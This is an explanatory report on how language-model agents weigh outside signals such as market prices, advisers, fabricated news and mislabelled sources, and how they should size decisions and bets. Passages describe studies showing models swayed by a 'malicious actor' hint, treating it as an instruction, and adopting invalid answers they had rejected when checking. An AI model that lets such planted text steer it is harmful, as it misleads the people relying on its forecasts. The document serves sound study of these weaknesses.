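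Finally, the agent should ask for the forecasts from separate runs, not only their average. Some spread is normal. Lu and Zhang found that repeating a forecast on the same evidence moved it by 6 points on average, even though each forecast was already the median of five samples. A service that returns 17% today might easily return 23% on a second attempt, on the other side of the agent's threshold. A larger spread often has a cause worth finding. Ten runs average 15% if they all return 15%, but also if eight return 8% and two return 43%. In the second case, the agent should find out which articles those two runs used that the others did not. If all ten runs use the same false report, their forecasts may be close together but wrong, so the agent also needs the list of articles for each run.

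## How do language models weigh outside signals today?

The previous sections worked out how much weight a signal deserves. An agent built on a language model may not do that arithmetic. It processes "the market gives a strike 35%" like any other sentence in its prompt, and its training determines how far its estimate moves. To measure that movement, researchers ask a model the same question with and without the signal, then compare the change in its answers with the change that Bayes' rule requires.

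### Advice of stated accuracy

Guo and colleagues gave exam questions with four possible answers to two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B. For each question, they picked one answer, right or wrong, and told the model that a predictor with a stated accuracy had chosen it. They ran each question 200 times, letting the model reason before it answered, and counted how often it chose that answer. The table shows the average change in the answer's log-odds.

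| Stated accuracy | Bayesian shift | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | falls without limit | +2.00 | +1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 | +1.52 |
| 25% (chance) | 0 | +2.70 | +1.59 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +2.89 | +1.61 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +3.30 | +1.68 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | +1.91 |
| 99% | +5.69 | +4.31 | +1.95 |

Raising the predictor's stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should raise the log-odds of its answer by 5.89, but it raised them by only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Both models moved toward the predictor's answer even when told that the predictor was never right. If the purchasing agent responded to a strike forecast as Gemma did, a worthless source would raise its log-odds by 1.59. That would take its probability of a strike from 10% to 35%, well above its 20% threshold.

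Because the weight a model gives a predictor changes so little with the predictor's accuracy, the same model can trust weak predictors too much and strong ones too little. Gemma gives too much weight to a predictor that is right half the time and too little to one that is right three quarters of the time. Qwen overreacts to weak predictors, is almost exactly right at 95% accuracy and underreacts at 99%, so it would look like a good Bayesian in a test that used only a 95% accurate source.

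The models can move away from an answer when the prompt rules it out directly. "A professor thinks the answer is not X" lowered the log-odds of X by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But the models failed to infer from "5% accurate" that the answer was probably wrong. Distrust of the stated accuracy could also make responses to it less steep, but it cannot explain the result for "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". That source still raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by about 0.44 in both models, enough to move a probability of 10% to 15%. In some of the reasoning the researchers examined, the model treated the suggestion as an instruction.

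When Guo and colleagues put a hint inside a mock web page, adding an explicit warning not to trust it reduced the shift by 1 to 2 units, but the shift stayed well above zero.

On some questions, a model was easy to sway no matter who was speaking. The shift caused by "my dog thinks the answer is X" correlated with the shift caused by "my friend" at 0.78 to 0.89 across Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM3. All three models have only 2 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers chose small models because they needed hundreds of runs per question. Larger models may weigh stated accuracy better.

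### When a model can see its first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, mainly on Gemma 3 12B. They asked the model to choose between two latitudes for a city, then showed it the answer and stated accuracy of a second, fictitious model. In some trials Gemma could see its own first answer. In others the researchers replaced that answer with "xx", although an experiment can't erase a person's memory of their answer in this way.

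When its first answer was hidden, the model overreacted to disagreement. Its confidence in that answer ended 30 percentage points below the Bayesian level on average. Its updates were 2.58 times the Bayesian size when the advice disagreed and 1.10 times when it agreed. The 2.58 figure may overstate the overreaction, because the ratio is computed for each trial and becomes very large when Bayes' rule calls for a tiny update.

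With two options, a Bayesian changes its answer when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma 3 12B usually changed its answer at much higher levels of confidence:

| Stated accuracy of opposing advice | A Bayesian switches below | Gemma 3 12B usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (chance) | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

This model did respond to stated accuracy, but too strongly. Between the first and last rows, the log-odds of its switching point rise by almost 2, compared with 0.85 for a Bayesian. Like the smaller models, it also responded strongly to advice that the prompt described as worthless.

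Showing the model its first answer had the opposite effect. When it could see that answer and received no advice, its confidence was 21 points too high. Opposing advice changed its answer 39% of the time, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more likely to keep answers they could see. GPT-4o overreacted to opposing advice as well, but the researchers could not compare o1-preview with a Bayesian reasoner because they had no access to its token probabilities.

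These results complicate the earlier advice that the purchasing agent should record its prior estimate before it looks at the price. The model's new estimate may stay too close to the 10% if that figure remains in the prompt, but the model may overreact to the market if the figure is removed. A safer design is to get an estimate from the model without showing it the price, store that estimate outside the prompt, and use ordinary software to combine it with the price.

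### How much of its own view a model keeps

A model can overreact because it gives the evidence too much weight or because it throws away part of its earlier view. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, separate the two. When a message proposes an answer, they describe that answer's log-odds against the correct one as

log-odds after = prior weight × log-odds before + evidence tilt

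The tilt is how strongly the message pushes toward the answer it proposes. For a Bayesian, the tilt is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio and the prior weight is 1.

Kawada and Kellis measured the prior weight by giving nine open models multi-step arithmetic problems. They recorded the probability each model gave to each of several wrong answers, then showed it those answers one at a time. If one wrong answer starts two log-odds units ahead of another, and the messages presenting them are equally persuasive, a Bayesian keeps the two-unit lead. In these models the lead shrank to between 0.4 and 1.3 units, which corresponds to prior weights of 0.20 to 0.65.

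A low prior weight could change the purchasing agent's decision before any evidence from the market price is added. If a model gave the agent's prior a weight of 0.4, the log-odds would move from −2.20 (10%) to −0.88 (29%), which is above the 20% threshold. Any weight below 0.63 would put the probability above that threshold.

In contrast, Guo and colleagues found that their three models kept nearly all of their earlier log-odds, with slopes between 0.9 and 1.1 when they fitted a similar line. They had the models reason first and counted final answers, whereas Kawada and Kellis read the probabilities at the point where the answer begins. Reasoning may restore a model's own view, but this explanation is untested because the two studies also used different models and tasks.

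The prior weight also depends on how the message arrives. It was 0.30 to 0.85 when a user mentioned the answer and 0.00 to 0.44 when the answer appeared as a tool's output. An agent that fetches a market price with a tool may therefore give its own view less weight than an agent whose user mentions the same price. Among messages from users, "my calculator showed" was more persuasive than "I believe the answer is" in all nine models, although anyone who can write into the prompt can claim to have used a calculator.

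Kawada and Kellis also tested what happens when a second message proposes the same answer. An exact repeat had little effect on most models, which is right for a copy. A second message in a different form still moved them, but less than the first. That would be reasonable if the second message came from an independent source, but not if it were a user's note repeating a market price the agent had already received from a tool. The models also gave later messages more weight, whereas a Bayesian's conclusion would not depend on the order.

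### One source, two effects

The same source can improve a weak model and damage a strong one. Kawada and Kellis gave their models wrong answers that were close to the correct ones. On problems that a model almost never solved alone, a near miss raised the share of correct answers from 0.4% to 15.6%. This was probably because it made neighboring numbers more plausible, including the right one. On problems that a model would have solved 76% of the time, a near miss cut the share of correct answers to 22%.

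How reliable a source must be therefore depends on who consults it. Let G be the model's accuracy alone, R its accuracy after a right answer from the source, and W its accuracy after a wrong one. Consulting the source helps if the source is right more often than

(G − W) / (R − W)

In the second case, G is 76% and W is 22%. If a right answer from the source would bring the model to 98%, the source has to be right more than 71% of the time to help. In the first case, G is below W, so the threshold is negative, and even a source that is always wrong in this particular way would help. A Bayesian that knew the source's reliability could never expect to lose by consulting it, since it could give the source no weight. The models did lose on some problems, but all nine still did better by always consulting a source that was right 80% of the time than by never consulting it.

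A source does the most harm when it repeats mistakes the model already tends to make. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 accepted its own most common wrong answer on 65% of trials and comparable wrong answers on 6%. A Bayesian would also find an answer more believable if they already leaned toward it. Even so, an agent that checks its forecast with another model trained on similar data is likely to see its own errors repeated. Tests that feed the agent random errors will underestimate this risk.

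### Answers a model has already rejected

A language model can recognize a bad signal when asked to check it and still adopt it when solving a problem. Kawada and Kellis tested this with logic puzzles in which the model must set a list of variables to true or false so that every constraint holds. Such puzzles are hard to solve, but a proposed solution is easy to check. When asked to check proposed solutions, eleven of twelve models rejected at least 90% of the invalid ones. When given the same solutions and asked to solve the puzzle, all twelve models adopted the invalid ones 93% to 100% of the time, and Qwen3-32B adopted every one despite having rejected them all when checking.

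The models checked answers and solved problems in separate conversations, so none could see its own verdict when it answered. They could also write out their working when checking. On physics and biology problems, ten of the twelve models used hardly any of their working space before adopting an answer. Gemma 4 31B, an exception, adopted wrong answers 45% of the time when it wrote least and 21% of the time when it wrote most. These results are therefore strong evidence that models do not check by default, but weaker evidence that they would ignore a check they had just made.

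*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) addresses that second question by testing six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Each model read a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as a customer retention rate, and then gave its own estimate. The researchers measured how far the estimate moved toward one dissenting source from the average of the others. This shift is like the weight on the signal, but in the units of the estimate instead of log-odds.

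In one thread, an analyst put retention at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.97% to 49.03%, while the other participants put it at about 82%. A valid interval for a sample of 2,400 would be about four percentage points wide. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed that the interval was suspiciously narrow but still estimated 52% to 55%, much closer to the analyst's figure than to the others'. Across all the threads, the dissenter was more persuasive when giving valid statistics than when only describing the method. Impossible statistics had about 74% of that extra effect.

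When Pradhan and Goley asked the models to review such a claim by itself, all six almost always identified the impossible interval. In the threads, the five models whose reasoning they could read questioned it in 12% to 29% of cases. Even when they did, they endorsed the source about half to three quarters of the time. So a model can note the problem in its reasoning and still give the source most of its weight.

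The researchers also tried prompts that told the models to verify the statistics. The strictest was a checklist of the exact flaws to look for. The table shows how it affected the weight that four of the models gave the dissenter.

| Model | Impossible statistics, without and with checklist | Valid statistics, without and with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67, 0.28 | 0.68, 0.50 |
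| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64, 0.19 | 0.72, 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48, 0.26 | 0.58, 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39, 0.38 | 0.40, 0.52 |

The checklist widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics in all six models, from 0.01 to 0.22 in Opus and from 0.10 to 0.28 in GPT-5.4. Pradhan and Goley call the result blanket skepticism, because models that trusted the impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less, but trust in the impossible ones fell further. The checklist's main weakness is that someone has to know in advance which flaw to list.

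### Experts, friends and other models

A label can change how much weight a model gives a signal, even when nothing else about the signal differs. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 yes-or-no questions and added a line such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO." The answer given in that line was right half the time, at random.

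Without any advice, the models answered 10% to 12% of reading-comprehension questions incorrectly. They followed a wrong answer 16% of the time when nine other AI models supposedly agreed on it, and 37% of the time when nine experts supposedly did. On moral questions, the rates were 39% for AI models and 64% for experts. Friends had about as much influence as other AI models. When an expert and an AI model disagreed, the tested models rarely changed their answer, but 81% to 95% of the changes were to the expert's side.

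Following the experts is not a mistake in itself, since the prompt gave no hint that they were guessing. When nine experts backed the wrong answer, Llama's log-odds shifted toward it by 7.97, which is the right shift for nine independent sources that are each right 71% of the time. Nine AI models shifted the log-odds by 3.70, which would be right if each source had 60% accuracy. A smaller shift for agreeing AI models also makes sense, because their errors overlap. But the difference comes entirely from the word the prompt uses to label the sources, and anyone can type that word.

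Lu and Zhang's forecasters, by contrast, hardly reacted to the name of a news agency on a fabricated article. That article was full-length and written to be persuasive. Here the model had only the label and a one-word answer, so it had less other information to weigh alongside the label.

### Two economic signals at once

An agent often receives several signals at once. *Bridging Expectation Signals* (Wang and Liu, 2026) assigned GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 the role of a household or a chief executive who expected income or profit to grow by 3%. The models then received one signal about their own income or firm and another about the national economy, each either +5% or −5%, and gave a new forecast.

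The researchers compared the answers with those of a Kalman filter, a standard rule for updating an estimate from noisy measurements. In their version, the weights on the old estimate and the two signals add up to 1, and neither signal changes the effect of the other. The models' weights added up to between 1.3 and 2.7. All three models gave the personal or company signal more weight than the national one. In most cases, the researchers also found a small negative interaction between the signals, which they interpret as each signal weakening the other's effect.

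Both departures from the benchmark have simpler explanations. The old estimate was always 3%, so the experiment could not show how forecasts respond when it changes. The prompt also presented the signals as changes, so a model could reasonably add an unexpected 5% to an expected 3% and answer 8%, even though this breaks the rule that the weights add up to 1. DeepSeek did this every time it played a chief executive with two good signals. A stronger reaction to bad news would produce the interaction. When GPT-4o played a household, it raised its forecast by 4 points after two good signals and cut it by 8 after two bad ones.

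Wang and Liu then fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 examples of the rule, with weights of 0.4 on the personal signal, 0.2 on the national one and 0.4 on the old estimate. The tuned model's answers varied less, and for households the interaction was no longer distinguishable from zero. The weights it gave these inputs still added up to about 1.6, so Wang and Liu conclude that fine-tuning reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

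The household answers suggest that the training worked better than this. In three of the four situations, the tuned model answered 6%, 4% and 2% every time. These figures equal the full 3% plus 0.4 times the first signal and 0.2 times the second. The model had apparently learned the two signal weights but applied them to changes instead of levels. In the fourth situation, where both signals were bad, its answers averaged −0.5%, while the same formula gives zero.

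### Market prices in the prompt

Prophet Arena is a live test in which models receive the current Kalshi price and a set of news reports, then give a probability. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 1,367 events, three quarters of them in sport. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187, a tie given the uncertainty. In a separate test on 100 events, models given only the price did almost as well on average as models given both the price and the news.

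The models' probabilities were close to most market prices but less extreme than the market's when an outcome was nearly certain. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave an extreme probability even when a contract cost almost a dollar, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed the price more closely. This difference can matter to an agent that insures against rare losses. If the market price implies a 98% chance that the port will stay open and the model estimates 92%, the calculated expected loss rises from $4,000 to $16,000.

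It is unclear whether this caution is an error. Yang and colleagues plotted only markets that settled as "Yes", where any forecast below the price looks too timid. Across all markets, the five models they highlight had smaller calibration errors than the prices.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* offers a harder test, because its agents could search for more evidence after seeing the price. On 200 market questions from ForecastBench, copying the price gave a Brier score of 0.034. The table shows how the agents scored with the same price in their prompts. In the second column, the agent also kept a structured note of its current probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions, and updated it after every search.

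| Model | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.044 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.038 | 0.041 |

Without the note, all three agents searched for more information and ended up less accurate than the price they started with. The note helped both Gemini models and made their repeated forecasts agree much more closely, but it had no measurable effect on GPT-5.4. Even the paper's full system, at 0.026, was not significantly better than the price. An agent needs a strong reason to depart from a market price, and these agents' searches often did not provide one.

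### Why models both overuse and underuse signals

The contradiction comes partly from the signals that researchers choose. Any response to worthless advice is too large, so an experiment that uses such advice can only show overuse. Market prices are hard to improve on, so most departures from them look like underuse. A model that responded moderately to every signal would fail both tests, and the two small models in Guo and colleagues' experiment respond in roughly this way.

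How a model weighs an outside signal also depends on whether it has already given an answer. When Kumaran and colleagues showed a model its own earlier answer, they could make it stick to that answer too firmly instead of overreacting to outside signals. Most forecasting tests give the model the price with the question, before it has written down its own view, which may be why GPT-4.5's forecasts on ForecastBench followed the prices almost perfectly.

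Other material in the prompt also affects how much weight the price gets. An agent that searches after reading a price adds articles to its prompt, and later messages carried more weight in Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic tests. The agent may therefore give the news too much weight and the market too little. This is a plausible explanation for the searching agents' poor results, but it is a guess, because none of these experiments varied a market's reliability and measured how far seeing the price moved the model's forecast.

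Psychologists have studied the same problem in people for decades, usually by asking someone for an estimate, showing them an adviser's estimate and letting them revise. Bajaj and Tiganj, citing work by Yaniv and a review by Bonaccio and Dalal, report that people can give advisers too much or too little weight, depending on how expert and confident the adviser seems. The best-known pattern is that people stay too close to their own first opinion. Language models behave similarly when their first answer is visible, but move too far from it when it is hidden. Pradhan and Goley note that people stop being impressed by a figure when they recognize that it is impossibly precise, whereas the models often kept following the source.

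The cleanest comparisons with Bayes' rule come from the weakest models. Guo and colleagues tested nothing above 4 billion parameters, Kawada and Kellis stopped at 70 billion, and the strongest model that Kumaran and colleagues could compare with a Bayesian was GPT-4o. Results for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are closer to the frontier, show that capable models can be swayed by impossible statistics and can do worse than a market price they have been given. But they don't show whether such a model would adjust its estimate by the right amount if told that a source is right 25% or 95% of the time. None of the studies covers the leading models of late 2026.

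## When should an agent act on a signal, and how much should it risk?

Once the purchasing agent has settled on a probability p, it still has to choose. Its 20% break-even point for rerouting is one case of a general rule, which is to act when

p > cost of acting / loss that acting avoids = 40,000 / 200,000 = 20%

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model and have used it since the 1950s to work out what a forecast is worth to different users. *GenCast* (2023), which presents an AI weather model, uses it the same way. The loss in the formula must include only what acting would avoid. If a strike would also congest the other port and cost the firm $40,000 there, rerouting avoids only $160,000, and the threshold rises to 25%.

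An error in the estimated probability adds expense only if it puts the agent on the wrong side of the threshold. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) scores forecasts by this added expense. In the port example, an estimate on the wrong side costs an average of $200,000 times the distance between the true probability and the 20% threshold. Estimating 35% when the truth is 45% costs nothing extra, because both are above 20%. Estimating 22% when the truth is 18% wastes $4,000 on average, and estimating 35% when the truth is 10% wastes $20,000.

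### When doubt about the source matters

Suppose two agents both put the chance of a strike at 22.5%. One has seen many similar disputes and is confident in that figure. The other, as in the earlier example, thinks the market is equally likely to be sound, which would make the chance 35%, or too thin to be informative, which would make it 10%. If they must decide now, both should reroute, because expected loss is proportional to the probability and so depends only on the average of the possible probabilities.

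The doubtful agent should pay up to $10,000 to find out whether the market is sound. It would reroute for $40,000 if the market is sound, and otherwise stay and accept an expected loss of $20,000. That averages $30,000, which is $10,000 less than rerouting without checking. The confident agent should pay nothing to find out, because its estimate doesn't depend on the market.

Waiting has a similar value. If the doubtful agent expects to learn in three days whether the market is sound, it should wait if rerouting will then cost less than $60,000. At $60,000, waiting costs an average of $40,000, the same as rerouting today. The agent could also hedge by reserving a place on the other route. A reservation that fixes the price of rerouting at $40,000 is worth up to $10,000 to the doubtful agent, and nothing to the confident agent if that agent expects no news.

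### What another check is worth

The agent can also look for evidence about the strike itself. Without more evidence, its expected cost is $40,000 or p × $200,000, whichever is smaller. With a perfect forecast, it would reroute only before strikes, at an expected cost of p × $40,000. The difference between these two expected costs is the most that any evidence could be worth. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) uses the same two quantities to value warnings of ice.

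Real checks are sometimes wrong. Suppose the agent can phone a contact at the port, who warns of a strike before 80% of strikes and before 20% of contract expiries that pass without one. The figures in the table are calculated as if the contact's errors were independent of the evidence behind the agent's estimate.

| Agent's estimate | Choice without a check | Value of a perfect forecast | Value of the phone call |
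|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Stay | $16,000 | $5,600 |
| 19.7% | Stay | $31,500 | $18,800 |
| 35% | Reroute | $26,000 | $9,600 |
| 53% | Reroute | $18,800 | $0 |

If the agent starts with a 19.7% estimate of a strike, a warning raises it to about 50% and reassurance lowers it to 6%, so the agent follows the contact's advice either way. If it starts at 53%, reassurance lowers the estimate only to 22%, and the agent would reroute whatever the contact said. The call is then worthless, even though the agent is very unsure about the strike. If the contact's advice is based only on the same market price, the call is worth much less than the table shows at any starting estimate.

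### How much to bet

An agent that trades contracts must also decide how much to bet. Suppose it thinks a strike is 45% likely and can buy a "Yes" contract for 35 cents. Betting everything would give the highest average profit, but one loss would wipe out its funds. The Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in 1956, instead maximizes the average logarithm of the agent's funds. This gives the fastest long-run growth if the agent keeps reinvesting and its probabilities are right.

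If the agent stakes a fraction f of its funds at price m, a win multiplies the funds by 1 + f(1−m)/m and a loss multiplies them by 1−f. The average log growth is

p log(1 + f(1−m)/m) + (1−p) log(1−f)

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives

f = (p − m)/(1 − m)

For a belief of 45% and a price of 35 cents, the formula gives a bet of 0.10/0.65, or 15.4% of the agent's funds. If p is below m, the agent should buy "No" with a fraction (m − p)/m of its funds, as *Condorcet Markets* (2023) shows. With the purchasing agent's original estimate of 10%, that would mean betting 71% of its funds against a strike. This would be reckless for an agent that has only read the news, because the formula treats the estimate as the true probability.

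*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, reports that most of them use only a fraction of the Kelly stake because the full stake is so sensitive to errors in the estimate. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show what the fraction means. Betting a fraction λ of the Kelly stake is the same as betting the full stake after changing the belief to

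λp + (1 − λ)m

Halving the 15.4% stake gives 7.7%, which is also the full stake for a belief of 40%, halfway between the agent's 45% and the market's 35%. If an agent has already moved its belief to 40% to account for the market price, halving its stake as well would make the same correction twice, and it would bet only 3.8%.

The next table shows how much the agent's funds grow per bet, on average over many bets at 35 cents.

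| True chance of the event | Stake of 15.4% | Stake of 7.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | +2.1% | +1.6% |
| 40% | 0.0% | +0.5% |
| 35% | −2.0% | −0.5% |

If the agent's 45% estimate is right, halving the stake reduces its growth by a quarter. If the true probability is 40%, the full stake is twice the correct size and produces no growth.

For a single Kelly bet, as for the decision to reroute, only the average probability matters. But when the agent makes several bets based on one source, it should also account for doubt about the source and stake less on each, because the bets may all be mistakes together.

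### Sizing rules in practice

In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) simulated bets on 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI models, using real market prices and outcomes. They compared bet-sizing rules for five leading forecasters. Full Kelly betting lost nearly everything with four of them. With the fifth it gained over 1,200%, but that figure is too uncertain to mean much.

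Buying a number of contracts proportional to the disagreement, p − m, did much better and returned between 7% and 39% of the money staked. The reason is an algebraic identity. If the true probability is t and the agent buys 2(p − m) contracts, its expected profit before fees is

2(p − m)(t − m) = (m − t)² − (p − t)² + (p − m)²

The first two terms on the right measure how much closer the agent is to the truth than the market is. The last term is never negative, so an agent that is more accurate than the market makes money on average. A less accurate agent can also make money on average if it bets on the correct side. For example, if the price is 35%, the agent's belief is 45% and the true probability is 38%, the agent is further from the truth than the market but still profits on average.

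These simulations did not account for the effect of the agent's own orders on the price, and most of the 18 models lost money. One of the researchers works for Kalshi. A 26-day live test turned $200 into $361, and the return was 24% without its three best and three worst trades. That is encouraging, but it is very little evidence of how an agent would do with large sums.

*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule by replaying 58 trades that an AI agent had proposed on Polymarket. Betting a flat $10 on each trade lost 10.7%, while betting in proportion to the agent's disagreement with the market lost 55.5%. The agent's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than always answering 50%, so its largest disagreements with the market were often its largest mistakes. Sizing bets by disagreement magnifies gains when the forecaster is skilled and losses when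 it is not. The paper's full system filtered out doubtful trades, used a quarter of the Kelly stake and limited exposure. It gained 15.9%, though on only 42 trades.

### The best-looking opportunity

An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate from among many will usually get less than it expected, because estimates that are too high by chance are more likely to be the highest. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's curse* reproduces their example, in which three options are all worth zero and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

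The optimizer's curse weakens when one option really is better. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an average disappointment of 0.54 when the options' true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 when they are two apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05, so the curse weakens more slowly than first reported.

Suppose an agent scans 100 markets that are all priced correctly, and the errors in its own estimates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The "Yes" contract that looks best to it will appear underpriced by about 12.5 points. Smith and Winkler propose shrinking every estimate toward a prior before comparing them. If real pricing errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the agent should multiply each apparent error by 2²/(2² + 5²), or 0.14. This reduces the 12.5 points to 1.7, which Kalshi's fee on a contract priced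 at 35 cents would almost cancel. If the agent has shrunk its estimates correctly, it doesn't need to adjust further for having picked the best one.

Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four frontier models forecast all 104 matches and place virtual bets. None had a better Brier score than the betting odds. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned the odds in every forecast but bet against the favored outcome 58% of the time, and lost 24% of the money it staked on those bets. ChatGPT and Gemini also lost money on such bets. Grok gained 33%, but placed only five of them. Favorites did unusually well in this tournament, so the losses exaggerate the danger of disagreeing with the market. They are still consistent with agents mistaking their own forecasting errors for errors in the odds.

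A trader also has to ask why somebody is willing to take the other side. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982 that, under idealized conditions, rational traders with the same starting beliefs would never trade on private information alone, because a buyer would infer from an offer to sell that the seller knew something. In practice people also trade for fun, to hedge, or because they are overconfident, so an offer is only partial evidence of private information. Lawrence Glosten and Milgrom showed in 1985 how professional dealers allow for the risk of trading with someone better informed. They keep a gap between their buying and selling prices, and use what they earn from uninformed customers to cover their losses to informed ones.

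Even a few informed traders can remove an agent's advantage. Suppose the agent believes a strike is 40% likely and offers to buy "Yes" at 35 cents. One trader in ten knows the outcome and sells only if there will be no strike. The others sell half the time regardless. A trader who sees the offer therefore sells with probability 45% if a strike is coming and 55% if not. By Bayes' rule, a sale lowers the agent's estimate from 40% to 35.3%, which reduces its expected profit from 5 cents to 0.3 cents before fees.

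### When many agents follow one price

A price contains information only because some traders gather it. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that if prices already reflected all information, nobody would pay to gather it, and prices would then have no information to reflect. Agents that copy the price rely on other people's research without adding any.

In the model of Beygelzimer and colleagues, the price is an average of traders' beliefs, weighted by their money and by the fraction of the Kelly stake they bet. A trader who fully accepts the market price bets nothing and so drops out of the average. Suppose informed traders think a strike is 15% likely, and a manipulator with 1% of all the money bets as if it were 95% likely. If all the other traders are informed, the manipulator raises the price only to 15.8%. If traders who accept the market price hold 90% of the money,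 the same manipulator raises it to 23%, which is enough to make agents with a 20% threshold reroute. So when more agents rely on a price, distorting it takes less money and can change more decisions.

Acting on a forecast can also change the event being forecast. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this made economic forecasting hopeless, because any forecast with enough authority would alter the outcome. Later economists replied that forecasters can account for this effect and choose a forecast that matches the outcome it brings about.

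Whether such a forecast exists depends on how people respond. Suppose losing cargo frightens the port's employers into settling, so that a strike is 35% likely if all shippers stay and 10% likely if all reroute. If every shipper uses the same 20% threshold, no published probability can be right, because anything above 20% lowers the true chance to 10% and anything below leaves it at 35%. But if shippers have different thresholds, so that the share who reroute is always twice the published probability, a forecast of 23.3% is correct, because 46.7% of shippers reroute and this lowers the chance from 35% to 23.3%. Giving many agents the same rule can therefore make it impossible for a public price to be right.

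*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that forecasting the outcome separately for each response can solve the problem. In the example, "35% if shippers stay and 10% if they reroute" is correct whatever the shippers do. This works only if the forecast affects the strike solely through the shippers' decision. If the union also hardens its demands when it sees the forecast, the conditional forecasts can be wrong too.

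Acting on a forecast can also help make it come true. Shippers may leave a port because the market price for a strike there is high, the port may then cut shifts, and the dockworkers may strike over the cuts. The price would look accurate in any track record, even though it helped cause the strike. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) analyzes this danger for models that guide medical treatment.

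One firm's rerouting is unlikely to affect a strike, and evidence that market prices change public events is mixed. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) argues that prices influence donors, officials and journalists more than voters, and mainly when a price move lasts. After the June 2024 US presidential debate, Donald Trump's price on Polymarket rose 11 cents, but only 2 cents of the rise remained four hours later. After the attempt on his life in July, a rise of the same size persisted. These cases show that price moves after prominent events can fade or last, but they don't show that either move changed anyone's behavior.

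### Prices that depend on a decision

Some markets are designed to give conditional forecasts directly. In these markets, the exchange refunds all bets unless a stated condition holds, such as "major shippers reroute this week." Robin Hanson has proposed using pairs of these markets to make decisions, an idea he calls futarchy.

Suppose a contract that pays out if there is a strike trades at 48 cents in the market that applies if shippers reroute, and at 10 cents in the one that applies if they stay. These prices can arise even if rerouting has no effect on strikes. Say the wage talks have a 30% chance of failing, and a strike is 60% likely if they fail and 5% likely otherwise, whether or not shippers reroute. Shippers reroute in 80% of the cases where talks fail and 10% of the others. Rerouting is then a sign that talks have failed, so the correct prices are 48 and 10 cents.

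The blogger Dynomight makes this argument in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, and adds that the problem remains even if market prices determine the decision. In one example, an organizer runs a market on whether each of two coins will land heads, flips the coin with the higher price, and refunds bets on the other. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise always lands tails. Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for B. If others discover that B always lands heads, its price will rise and the bet will pay, and if they discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall and traders will get a refund.

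Dynomight also argues that no payout formula can fix this as long as a low final price cancels the bets. Traders have no reason to include what would have happened after a cancellation in their bids, because it never affects anyone's payout.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that the coin prices are biased, but says this is because new information arrives after traders set the prices and before someone decides. He proposes letting insiders trade, announcing the timing shortly before the decision, and adding "wait" as an option. In an experiment with the coins, traders priced B well above A, but the prices became accurate once the organizer revealed what B was, before the market closed. These remedies are sensible for a firm that runs its own market, but the purchasing agent usually reads prices from someone else's. It can't control who trades there or when the decision comes, so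 it should treat the prices as evidence of correlation. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, says a conditional forecast can be read causally if a specific person is deciding, that person supplies the context, and the decision is soon and hard to reverse.

Deciding at random is a more reliable remedy, because a random decision reveals nothing about the wage talks. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always picking the best-priced option can reward dishonest bids, while a suitable random rule can restore the incentive for honesty. The random rule may still pick the best-priced option most of the time. *Replication Markets* (2020) gives the example of a 5% chance, the same for every study, that researchers will try to replicate it.

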